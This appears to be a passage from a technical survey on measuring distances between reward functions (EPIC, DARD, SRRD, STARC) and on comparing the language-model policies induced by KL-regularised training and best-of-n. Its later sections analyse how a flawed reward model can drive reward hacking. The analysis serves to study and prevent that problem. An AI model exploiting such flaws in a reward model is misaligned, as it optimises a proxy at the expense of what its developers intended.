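| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Arm: EPIC | Arm: DARD | Arm: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct up to shaping, noise on impossible transitions | 0.64 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.53 | 0 | 83.4 |
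| Learned from values on EPIC's transitions | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Learned from values on real transitions | 0.69 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.18 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.70 | 0.11 | 10.8 | 0.17 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

Policies trained on the ground-truth reward got 9.6 with the balls and 82.4 with the arm. The second and third rows show why EPIC fails here. Both rewards led to good policies, but EPIC gave a small distance only when the training data included the kinds of transitions EPIC scores.

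Wulfe and colleagues included the squared distance between the two states in the reward models' inputs for the ball task to make the problem visible. The robot arm results are therefore better evidence of how often EPIC might mislead in practice. In that task, the reward learned from comparisons had a slightly smaller EPIC distance to the true reward than the one learned from values on real transitions, although its policies got less than half the return of the other's. DARD ranked the two correctly, but the distances were 0.064 and 0.050, so a developer who saw only those figures wouldn't expect such a large difference in return.

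The transition model can be learned. Replacing the simulator with a neural network usually changed the distances little. They changed most with expert data in the arm task, where the distance for the reward learned from values fell from 0.184 to 0.143, but the ranking stayed the same.

DARD also works poorly when neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward, as happens when a robot takes many tiny steps and the reward is its distance from the goal. Subtracting the neighbourhood average then leaves mostly noise. Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in the same maze where EPIC had done well.

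The better distance for a developer depends partly on whether the environment will change after training. The reward in the first row is equivalent to the true reward as long as impossible transitions stay impossible. If some became possible, that reward would give them random scores. EPIC's large distance would then be a useful warning, while DARD's distance of zero would be misleading.

### When only some rewards are available

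EPIC and DARD both require the reward for every transition in their formulas, but a recorded dataset may contain rewards only for observed transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) studies what happens when most transitions are missing.

The usual estimate of EPIC's averages divides by the number of transitions that should be present, so missing ones effectively count as zero. Nyanhongo and colleagues simulated eight states with one action and a reward of 1 for every transition, then shaped the rewards with 1,000 random sets of potentials. Canonicalisation should give the same value for every set, and it did with complete data, but the standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

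Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), takes its averages over states that follow one another in the data. These averages leave some potentials behind, so the canonical form includes four more terms to cancel them. Let $\bar R(X,Y)$ be the average reward for going from $X$ to $Y$, where each is a state or a set of states. Grouped by powers of $\gamma$, the canonical form is

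$$\begin{aligned}C(R)(s,a,s') = {}& R(s,a,s') - \bar R(s,S_2)\\ &+ \gamma\bigl[\bar R(s',S_1) - \bar R(S_3,S_4) + \bar R(S_3,S_6) - \bar R(S_2,S_6)\bigr]\\ &+ \gamma^2\bigl[\bar R(S_1,S_5) - \bar R(S_4,S_5)\bigr]\end{aligned}$$

The sets $S_1$ and $S_2$ contain the successors of $s'$ and $s$, respectively, and $S_5$ and $S_6$ contain the successors of $S_1$ and $S_2$. $S_3$ contains all starting states in the data, and $S_4$ contains their successors. Only $\bar R(S_3,S_6)$ and $\bar R(S_4,S_5)$ pair states that need not follow one another. These two terms should still include some observed transitions, because $S_3$ contains $S_2$ and $S_4$ contains $S_1$.

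Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper bounds on how much shaping remains when these less natural pairs are missing but all the others are present. Let $M$ be the largest potential and $Z$ the largest unshaped reward. The relative error is at most $M/(3Z)$ for SRRD, $2M/(3Z)$ for DARD and $M/Z$ for EPIC. These errors are divided by $Z$ times the number of terms in the canonical form, which is eight for SRRD and four for DARD and EPIC. Without that division, the bound is $8M/3$ for both SRRD and DARD, and $4M$ for EPIC, so the theorem doesn't show that SRRD leaves less shaping than DARD.

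The experiments are better evidence for SRRD. Nyanhongo and colleagues took a reward function and a shaped copy, sampled transitions from each with a random policy, and measured the distance between the two, which should be zero. In 20 by 20 versions of a gridworld and the ball task, SRRD needed less data than DARD to get close to zero, and DARD generally did better than EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, fewer than 10% of transitions appeared in the data however long the agent ran, and EPIC did barely better than a correlation without canonicalisation. SRRD also did best when the researchers filled in missing rewards by regression.

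The researchers then used the distances to identify which agent a reward function came from, by finding the most similar labelled examples. The tests covered seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. Across the 28 combinations, average accuracy was 67.3% without canonicalisation, 69.9% with EPIC, 70.0% with DARD and 73.6% with SRRD. SRRD's lead tended to be larger for hand-specified rewards than for rewards inferred from behaviour. The researchers had shaped some of the hand-specified rewards themselves.

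SRRD and DARD need more computation than EPIC because their averages depend on each transition's successors. Their running time grows with the square of the number of state-action samples used for each transition, whereas EPIC can reuse one set of samples for all transitions. Nyanhongo and colleagues left the STARC distances out of their tests because calculating value functions would take even more computation. They also prove an upper bound on regret for SRRD, but they did not measure the regret of trained policies in either experiment.

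## Which distances bound the loss from using the wrong reward?

A distance helps a developer choose between reward models only if it bounds how much return the developer can lose by choosing the wrong one. EPIC and SRRD have upper bounds on regret, but nobody has proved one for DARD. Skalse and colleagues specified the conditions such a bound should meet, showed that EPIC's bound does not meet them, and built the Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics, a family of distances with bounds that do.

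### Soundness and completeness

A pseudometric $d$ is sound if a small distance is enough to guarantee low regret. More precisely, there must be a constant $U$ such that, for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ and any two policies with $J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)$,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \bigl(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\bigr) \cdot d(R_1, R_2)$$

The left side is what we lose under $R_1$ if an optimiser moves from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ because $\pi_2$ scores at least as well under $R_2$. The bracket is the range of returns that policies can achieve under $R_1$, so the bound limits this loss as a fraction of that range. $U$ may depend on the environment but not on the reward functions.

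The definition covers all pairs of policies, which makes it much stricter than a bound for optimal policies. Exactly optimising R4, which scores the four responses 1, 2, 9 and 0, leads to no regret under R1. But a policy that answers c 22% of the time and d otherwise scores 2 under R4, the same as always answering b, and only 0.67 under R1. Moving from b to this mixture lowers the R1 score by 1.33, or 44% of R1's range of 3, and no other pair of policies does worse.

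Soundness is easy to achieve on its own. If we set the distance between any two different reward functions to 1, the inequality holds with $U = 1$, but the distance is useless. We also want a large distance to imply that something can go wrong. A pseudometric is complete if there is a positive constant $L$ such that, for all $R_1$ and $R_2$, some pair of policies with $J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)$ satisfies

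$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \ge L \cdot \bigl(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\bigr) \cdot d(R_1, R_2)$$

The definition also requires a distance of zero between any two reward functions that give all policies the same return. A distance that is both sound and complete is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

### Building a STARC metric

A STARC metric takes three steps.

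1. Canonicalise. Map each reward function to one representative of all those that differ from it by potential shaping and redistribution over next states. The map must be linear, although Skalse and colleagues think this requirement could be dropped with some effort.
2. Normalise. Divide the result by its size, as measured by some norm, unless it is zero everywhere. This removes the effect of positive scaling.
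3. Measure. Take the distance between the two results, using a norm or anything that agrees with a norm up to constant factors, such as the angle between them.

EPIC and DARD take similar steps, but their canonical forms remove only shaping. To remove redistribution as well, one has to use the environment's transition probabilities $\tau$. The most practical way to do this is value-adjusted levelling (VAL). Choose any policy $\pi$ and use the same one for every reward function. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ under $\pi$. Then

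$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\bigl[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\bigr]$$

This is the expected return from taking action $a$ once and then following $\pi$, minus the expected return from following $\pi$ from the start. VAL replaces each reward with how much better the action is than what $\pi$ does on average.

Shaping with potential $\Phi$ lowers $V^\pi(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the added terms cancel. Redistribution has no effect because the formula averages over next states. For the heater that works 80% of the time, the reward of 1 for success and the reward of 4 for failure both average 0.8. If $\pi$ switches the heater on half the time, VAL gives 0.4 for on and −0.4 for off for both rewards, so the distance is zero.

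Skalse and colleagues say that $V^\pi$ can be calculated in a different environment, chosen to make the calculation easy. This works for shaping but not for redistribution. With a heater that never fails, $V^\pi$ is 0.5 under the reward for success and 0 under the reward for failure. Using those values for the 80% heater gives 0.3 and −0.5 under the reward for success and 0.8 and 0 under the reward for failure, so the distance between these two equivalent rewards is positive. Averaging each reward over the real next states before calculating $V^\pi$ would fix this.

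Another way to canonicalise is to choose the reward function with the smallest norm in each equivalence class. For the Euclidean norm ($L_2$, the square root of the sum of squares), this is an orthogonal projection. It gives tighter regret bounds than other choices, but Skalse and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it takes too much computation.

For one prompt and a policy that gives all four responses equal probability, VAL subtracts the average score. R1 becomes (−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, −1.5) and R3 becomes (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5). Both have an $L_2$ norm of 2.24, and after we divide each by that norm, the distance between them is 1.55.

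| Compared with R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARC distance (VAL, $L_2$ norms, maximum 2) | 0 | 1.55 | 0.48 |
| Share of range lost, exact optimisation | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Share of range lost, worst pair of policies | 0 | 100% | 44% |

Using R3 can lose the whole range, but its distance from R1 is below the maximum of 2 because it still ranks a, b and c correctly. Only an exact opposite of R1 is at distance 2. The distance gives an upper bound on regret but doesn't measure it.

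### Why STARC metrics are sound

The proof compares returns under the standardised rewards produced by the first two steps. If the standardised versions of $R_1$ and $R_2$ differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere, then any policy's standardised returns differ by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, because its discounted visit frequencies add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Standardising doesn't change how a reward function orders policies. So if $\pi_2$ does at least as well as $\pi_1$ under $R_2$, its standardised return under $R_1$ can be lower than that of $\pi_1$ by at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$.

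The result is in standardised units, and multiplying it by the norm of the canonical reward converts it back to the original units. For R1 and R4, the largest difference is 0.365, on response b. There is only one step, so the regret is at most 0.73 in standardised units and 1.63 in the units of R1, compared with an actual worst case of 1.33.

The last step is to replace the norm with the range of returns. The range is zero only for rewards that give every policy the same return, and canonicalisation maps all of those to the zero reward. The range is therefore a norm on canonical rewards. Any two norms on a finite-dimensional space agree up to constant factors, so the norm in the bound is at most a constant times the range.

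### Why STARC metrics are complete

The proof of the lower bound uses the polytope of visit frequencies that policies can achieve. If two standardised rewards are a distance $d$ apart, the angle between them is at least a constant times $d$. Only the part of each reward parallel to the polytope affects comparisons between policies, so the proof projects both rewards onto the subspace parallel to the polytope. The projection can make the angle smaller, but only by a limited factor, because canonicalisation has already removed everything the projection would reduce to zero.

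The polytope contains a small ball. If the angle between the projected rewards is $\theta$, two policies at opposite ends of some diameter of this ball have equal returns under $R_2$, but their returns under $R_1$ differ by the product of the ball's diameter, $\sin\theta$ and the length of $R_1$'s projection. For angles up to 90 degrees, $\sin\theta$ is at least $2\theta/\pi$, so the regret grows at least in proportion to the distance.

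The published proof also uses this construction for larger angles, where it fails. If $R_2$ is the exact opposite of $R_1$, policies with equal returns under one have equal returns under the other, so the construction gives zero regret. The theorem is still true, because for angles above 90 degrees we can instead move through the ball in the direction that lowers the return under $R_1$ fastest, which raises the return under $R_2$.

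### How much do different STARC metrics agree?

In a given environment, any two distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ that are both sound and complete are equal up to constant factors. That is, there are positive constants $l$ and $u$ such that $l\,d_1 \le d_2 \le u\,d_1$ for every pair of reward functions. Skalse and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect to improve substantially on STARC metrics.

If one STARC distance approaches zero as a learner gets more data, all of them do, which is convenient for theory. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a STARC metric to measure how far a reward inferred from someone's behaviour may be from their true reward when the learner's model of that behaviour is wrong. The metric uses the smallest representative and halves the $L_2$ distance, so values run from 0 to 1. Skalse and Abate use this version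 because it makes proofs easier, and note that the choice matters little for their results.

The choice of distance can matter a great deal to a developer comparing two reward models. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 possible responses, half of them good with a score of 1 and half bad with a score of 0. Model P is correct except that it gives one bad response 1.1. Model Q gives half of the good responses 0.8 instead of 1. We can apply VAL with a uniform policy and then use either $L_2$ norms or $L_\infty$ norms, which take the largest absolute value.

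| Distance from the true reward | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| STARC with $L_2$ norms | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| STARC with $L_\infty$ norms | 2 | 0.36 |
| Share of range lost, worst pair of policies | 100% | 20% |

The two metrics rank P and Q in opposite orders. Under $L_2$ norms, P looks seven times closer to the truth than Q, although an exact optimiser of P would choose a bad response and an exact optimiser of Q would choose a good one. The theorem still holds, because $U$ is at least 45 here. $U$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of possible responses. A language model can give so many responses that the theorem provides no useful guarantee for any distance we could hope to measure.

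With $L_\infty$ norms, a $U$ of 2 is enough for one prompt, however many responses there are. But calculating that distance requires finding the response with the largest difference, which a random sample will probably miss. Neither version avoids the problem of rare, badly scored responses.

### Why EPIC's regret bound isn't enough

Gleave and colleagues' bound covers optimal policies only. Skalse and colleagues extend it to any two policies with $J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)$, in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor:

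$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \lVert R_1\rVert \cdot D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)$$

This bound resembles soundness, but it uses the size of $R_1$ where soundness uses the range of returns. Redistribution can make a reward function arbitrarily large without changing the range of returns. As an example, we compare two rewards for the heater that works 80% of the time, with a reward of 0 for leaving it off.

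| | Room warms | Room stays cold | Average for switching on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 1,001 | −3,999 | 1 |
| Reward B | 999 | −4,001 | −1 |

The optimal policy switches the heater on under A and leaves it off under B. Following B when A is right therefore loses 1, the whole range of expected return under A. The EPIC distance is only about 0.0002 if all four combinations of setting and outcome have equal weight, because the rewards for the individual outcomes are almost perfectly correlated. Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds, but it allows a regret of up to 32 because the root mean square of A is about 2,060. The STARC distance between A and B is 2, the maximum.

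Skalse and colleagues prove that pairs like this exist in every environment, and that EPIC is therefore never sound. Their proof takes two opposite rewards, shrinks them, and adds the same large amount of redistribution to both. The construction requires rewards that depend on the next state as well as on the action. A reward model that scores a response to a single prompt has no next state. In that setting, the EPIC distance with uniform coverage is exactly half the STARC distance with $L_2$ norms, so EPIC is as sound as STARC.

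EPIC isn't complete either. Suppose one reward gives 1 if the heater warms the room and 0.1 if it fails, another gives 0.1 and 1, and leaving the heater off gives 0. Switching it on is better under both, however reliable it is, but the EPIC distance is 0.76. (This pair is also an exception to Skalse and Abate's result that only shaping and positive scaling preserve the ordering of policies under all transition dynamics.)

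DARD uses the transition probabilities but isn't complete in every environment. Skalse and colleagues' counterexample has three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle, whatever the agent does. Its two rewards are zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones. Every policy earns zero under both, but the DARD distance between them is positive because the last term in DARD's canonical form includes some impossible transitions. That term also depends on the present and next states together in a way that potential shaping can't reproduce. A reward function and its DARD canonical form may therefore order policies differently, and canonicalising a second time may change the result. Whether DARD is sound is an open question.

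### One environment or all of them?

Gleave and colleagues argue that no reward distance can bound regret from below in arbitrary environments. The completeness of STARC metrics does not contradict this, because the two papers make different assumptions about the environment.

EPIC gives a pair of reward functions the same distance in every environment. In some environments a large difference between the rewards does no harm, so the EPIC distance can't give a lower bound on the loss. A STARC distance is specific to one environment. In Gleave and colleagues' example, the next state is random whatever the agent does. VAL then turns every reward that depends only on the state into zero, so the STARC distance between any two of them is zero. This is correct because every policy does equally well under such rewards.

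The disadvantage is that the STARC distance has to be recalculated whenever the environment changes. For example, the reward of 1 for a warm room and the one that gives −2.8 for success and 15.2 for failure have a STARC distance of 0 with a heater that works 80% of the time, but 2 with one that works 90%. The EPIC distance is 0.86 for both heaters if the four combinations have equal weight.

A developer who knows where the policy will run can use that environment's transition probabilities, as Skalse and colleagues recommend. VAL requires only the ability to try actions and observe what happens, not a formula for those probabilities. If the environment is unknown, EPIC's large distance is a more useful warning than STARC's zero. Skalse and colleagues accept that environment-independent distances are possible but have weaker guarantees.

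### Tests in random environments

Skalse and colleagues tested how well distances track regret in 192 randomly generated environments, each with 32 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They drew pairs of random rewards. Because such pairs are nearly always unrelated, they moved from one reward to the other in 16 steps to get some pairs that were close together. This gave 49,152 comparisons. For each, they found the optimal policies for both rewards and averaged the normalised regret in the two directions.

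They then correlated this regret with 223 pseudometrics, which combined different ways of canonicalising, normalising and measuring.

| Canonical form | Correlation with regret, $L_2$ norms | Best combination of norms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 |

With the norms that EPIC and DARD normally use, VAL is clearly better than both. VAL did best with $L_1$ norms, which add up absolute values. But the highest correlation, 0.876, came from a distance that removes only shaping and so isn't a STARC metric. It used a norm that weights each transition by its probability. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this has much the same effect as removing redistribution, because impossible transitions get zero weight. DARD with a similar norm got 0.861, slightly more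 than VAL with $L_2$ norms.

The stronger evidence for VAL is that it depends less on the choice of norms. As long as the reward is normalised in some way, VAL's correlation stays between 0.71 and 0.87, whereas EPIC's canonical form gives correlations from 0.05 to 0.83. Without normalisation, VAL's correlation is below 0.2.

The test was hard for EPIC because most of its weight fell on values that couldn't affect behaviour. The random rewards had an independent value for every next state, and about 84% of the transitions almost never happened. The gap might be smaller for rewards that mostly depend on the state and action. The experiment measured regret only between optimal policies, so it doesn't test the stronger guarantee for arbitrary pairs of policies.

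### Estimating the distance for a robot arm

In small environments, one can calculate STARC distances exactly in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. In larger ones, one has to estimate $V^\pi$, usually by training a neural network to predict the returns of $\pi$, and then estimate the norms from sampled transitions. Skalse and colleagues tried this on Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its fingertip to a target, using a random policy for $\pi$ and comparing four rewards with the true one.

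| Reward | Estimated distance | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| True reward plus a less important second target | 1.26 | Small |
| Random | 1.38 | About 1.41 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimated distances put the rewards in the right order but are inaccurate. A reward equivalent to the true one should be at an angle of 0 degrees from it, but the estimated distance corresponds to 53 degrees. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise, which increases the distance whatever direction the noise is in. They argue that this isn't a fundamental problem if the aim is only to rank rewards.

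Even for ranking, the estimated distances differ by only small margins. The reward with a second target is similar to the true one, but its estimated distance is much closer to that of a random reward than to zero. A developer who measured 0.9 for a real reward model couldn't tell whether it was equivalent to the true reward or seriously wrong, and multiplying such a noisy distance by an unknown $U$ gives no usable bound on regret. The experiment also includes no comparison with EPIC or DARD and no trained policies.

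Nyanhongo and colleagues also object that estimating value functions can take about as much computation as training policies. VAL differs from policy training, though, because it evaluates one fixed policy and doesn't search for a good one, so it can't fail the way policy training did in Gleave and colleagues' maze. But each reward model needs its own value function, and the Reacher result suggests that a rough estimate isn't good enough.

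### What the guarantees leave out

The proofs assume finitely many states and actions because they rely on all norms being equivalent. Reacher has continuous states and actions, so distances computed there would have no proven link to regret even without noise. Skalse and colleagues list an extension to continuous environments as future work.

Skalse and colleagues' definition of regret may also be stricter than a developer needs, and they suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances. Scores of −50, 2.9, 3 and −1 have the same best response as R1, but their STARC distance from R1 is 1.16, more than twice R4's. That distance overstates the risk if the developer is sure to optimise exactly, but it is warranted if training might stop early, because these scores rate d far above a while R1 rates d as the worst response.

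## How are the induced policies of language models compared?

A language model can give so many responses that the STARC regret bounds are of no practical use for it. But in its one-step setting, the optimal policy under KL regularisation has a simple formula. We can therefore use the reference probabilities and two reward models' scores to work out how differently the two optimal policies would behave, without training either policy.

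### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

For one prompt $x$, the optimiser wants the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference policy. The solution multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)}, \qquad Z_r(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

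To see why this is optimal, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z_r$. If we put this into the objective, the reference policy cancels. What remains, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) writes it, is

$$\beta \log Z_r(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_r(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

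The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is zero when $\pi = \pi_r$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi_r$ is the only optimum.

In the example with four responses, R1 is the ground truth and R3 gives the worst response, d, the highest score. The formula gives these policies:

| Response | Reference | R1, β = 1 | R3, β = 1 | R1, β = 0.25 | R3, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 18.4% | 17.1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
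| b | 30% | 29.9% | 27.9% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| c | 19% | 51.6% | 48.1% | 97.1% | 25.6% |
| d | 1% | 0.1% | 6.9% | 0.00003% | 73.6% |

### Which changes to the reward matter?

Adding a function $f(x)$ of the prompt to every score multiplies each exponential and the normaliser $Z_r(x)$ by the same factor, $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, so the policy stays the same. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only in this way. Equivalent functions also give the same Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the part of the reward that comparisons can't determine doesn't affect the policy.

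They also show that every equivalence class contains a reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. For R1 at $\beta = 1$, subtracting $\log Z$, which is 2.00, gives this reward, with scores of −1, 0, 1 and −2. Each score is the logarithm of the factor by which training changes that response's probability. For example, c has a score of 1, so its probability rises by a factor of $e$, from 19% to 51.6%. Any policy trained from the reference therefore defines a reward, which is why DPO doesn't need a separate reward model.

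Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, build a training method on the same idea. They sample responses from many language models and train a network to give a pair of responses a higher score if both came from the same model. After fine-tuning on human rankings, their 7-billion-parameter version reached 81.0% ranking accuracy on science and technology questions, compared with 54.8% for the baseline they cite.

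Rescaling the reward does not change the result of exact optimisation, but it does change this policy, as doubling R1 did earlier, because the formula depends on $r/\beta$. Some training procedures remove this dependence. According to *PoEM*, the GRPO algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation within each prompt, so R1 and 2 × R1 would produce the same policy. PPO, another common algorithm, keeps the scale when the KL penalty is part of the reward.

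The effective penalty can also differ from the $\beta$ a developer sets. Some developers periodically reset the reference policy to the current one during training. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another $e^{r/\beta}$, so $k$ rounds lead to the same optimum as one round with $\beta/k$, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Four rounds with R3 at $\beta = 1$ would raise d to 74%. In that paper's experiments, resets and a lower $\beta$ had equivalent effects on the reward model's score, but resets gave a significantly higher true reward. The formula describes only the final optimum, so it can't explain that difference.

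### The divergence between two induced policies

If we divide one induced policy by another, the reference probabilities cancel. Taking the logarithm and averaging over the first policy's responses gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_2) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_1}\bigl[r_1(x,y) - r_2(x,y)\bigr] + \log\frac{Z_2(x)}{Z_1(x)}$$

For R1 and R3 at $\beta = 1$, the scores differ only on d, which R1's policy gives 0.135% of the time. The first term is −4 × 0.00135, or −0.005. The normalisers are 7.40 and 7.94, so the second term is 0.070 and the divergence is about 0.06.

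| | R3, β = 1 | R3, β = 0.25 | R4, β = 1 | R4, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL from R1's policy to this one | 0.06 | 1.33 | 2.25 | 0.67 |
| KL from this policy to R1's | 0.21 | 10.4 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Ground-truth score lost | 0.16 | 2.19 | −0.67 | −0.03 |
| Loss including the KL penalty | 0.21 | 2.61 | 0.65 | 0.007 |

With $\beta = 1$, R3's policy is close to R1's, while the policy for R4, which raises c's score from 3 to 9, is much further away. With $\beta = 0.25$, R4's policy is closer to R1's than R3's is, because lowering $\beta$ pushes the policies for R1 and R4 towards the same response, c, and R3's towards d. Which reward model is closer to the ground truth by this measure therefore depends on how strongly the developer will optimise it.

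The direction of the divergence matters too. R1's policy almost never gives d, the response that R3 gets wrong, so an average over that policy's responses gives d little weight. At $\beta = 0.25$, averaging over responses from R3's policy instead raises the divergence from 1.33 to 10.4.

As with Boltzmann policies, the regret on the penalised objective is $\beta$ times this second divergence. The last row of the table shows this regret. The row above it leaves out the penalty, which is why R4's losses there are negative.

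For the ground-truth score alone, we can use Pinsker's inequality, as Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) do in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*. The loss is at most the range of the true reward times $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, with the KL divergence taken in either direction. With the smaller of the two divergences, the bounds for R3 are 0.54 at $\beta = 1$ and 2.45 at $\beta = 0.25$, the second of which is close to the actual loss of 2.19.

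### When prediction error is enough

Under weak optimisation, the divergence is closely related to ordinary prediction error. *PoEM* approximates the divergence by the variance of the score difference over responses from the first policy, divided by $2\beta^2$. As $\beta$ grows, the first policy approaches the reference policy, under which this variance equals the mean squared error after centring the scores. For R3, that error is 0.158, so the approximation gives a divergence of 0.00079 at $\beta = 10$. The exact value is 0.00077.

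The approximation fails when the score differences are large compared with $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.25$, the variance over R1's own responses gives an estimate of 0.00004, while the actual divergence is 1.33, because R1's policy almost never produces d.

*PoEM* also proves a bound that holds for any $\beta$. If two reward models' scores never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, apart from a shift that depends on the prompt, the divergence is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta^2)$ and the regret on the penalised objective is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, the regret is at most 0.005, whereas an exact optimiser could lose up to 0.2. Small errors therefore do much less harm under a KL penalty, but the bound requires a limit on the error for every possible response, which nobody can check for a language model.

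### Best-of-n depends only on rankings

Any two reward models that rank responses in the same order induce the same best-of-n policy. R1 and R4 therefore have identical best-of-n policies, although their KL-regularised policies differ considerably at $\beta = 1$.

R3 returns d whenever at least one of the n samples is d, which has probability $1 - 0.99^n$, or about 10% at n = 10 and 63% at n = 100. Between n = 10 and n = 100, the divergence from R1's best-of-n policy to R3's rises from 0.10 to 1.01, and the loss in ground-truth score rises from 0.27 to 1.90. R3's ground-truth score is highest at n = 10.

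The distance from the reference policy doesn't show any of this. Aminian and colleagues cite a general upper bound of $\log n - 1 + 1/n$ on the KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the reference policy. At n = 10 the bound is 1.40, whether the reward model is perfect or terrible.

Best-of-n and KL regularisation can produce policies that score differently under the ground truth even when they are about equally far from the reference. With R3, best-of-10 has a divergence of 1.24 from the reference, and KL regularisation with $\beta = 0.5$ has a divergence of 1.25. But best-of-10 gives d 9.6% of the time and scores 2.60 under the ground truth, while the KL-regularised policy gives d 23.6% of the time and scores 2.11. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the reference, whereas the exponential weighting in KL regularisation has no such limit.

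Best-of-n isn't always safer, because it uses only the ranking of the scores, not the gaps between them. If R3 scored d at 3.01, barely above c, best-of-10 would still give d 9.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for the KL-regularised policy with $\beta = 0.5$. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the two methods with similar calculations, plotting true reward against KL divergence for a proxy whose scores are spread evenly over the reference responses.

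Soft best-of-n samples n responses and chooses one with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. It becomes ordinary best-of-n as $\beta$ approaches zero, and it approaches the KL-regularised policy as n grows. Aminian and colleagues tested it on a small language model with one strong and one weak reward model, using another language model's judgements as the true reward. With the weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft best-of-n lessened this decline.

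Their regret bound uses a measure of error that depends on how strongly the policy is optimised:

$$\varepsilon_\beta = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\bigl[e^{(r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y))^2/\beta}\bigr]$$

For very large $\beta$, this is the mean squared error, and as $\beta$ approaches zero it becomes the largest squared error on any response. For R3, it rises from 0.16 to 16 as $\beta$ falls, and is already 11.4 at $\beta = 1$. But the measure isn't suitable for comparing reward models unless the scores are centred first. R2, which adds 10 to every score in R1, has an error of 100 at every $\beta$, even though its policy is the same as R1's.

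### Estimating the comparison from reference samples

Nobody can add up the terms of $Z$ over every possible response from a language model, but we can estimate it from a sample.

1. Draw responses to each prompt from the reference policy and score them with both reward models.
2. For each reward model, average $e^{r/\beta}$ over the sample to estimate $Z$.
3. Weight each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by the total of these weights. Weighted averages then replace averages over the induced policy.

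This is self-normalised importance sampling. The same sample can be used for any number of reward models and any values of $\beta$, and the same weights can be used to estimate both the divergence and the regret. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) note in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that the estimates are biased and that their quality depends on how closely the sampling policy matches the target.

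Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions an accurate estimate needs a sample of about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence from the target policy to the one we sample from. For R3's policy, this sample size is about 1.5 at $\beta = 1$ and 25 at $\beta = 0.25$. The rule is only approximate, since a sample of 25 misses d 78% of the time.

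Getting a small mean squared error can require a larger sample. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) relates the required sample size to the chi-squared divergence, which is 54 for R3's policy at $\beta = 0.25$. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains why this rule differs from the one based on the KL divergence. The KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which reduces the influence of rare, very large weights. The mean squared error can even be infinite when the KL divergence is finite.

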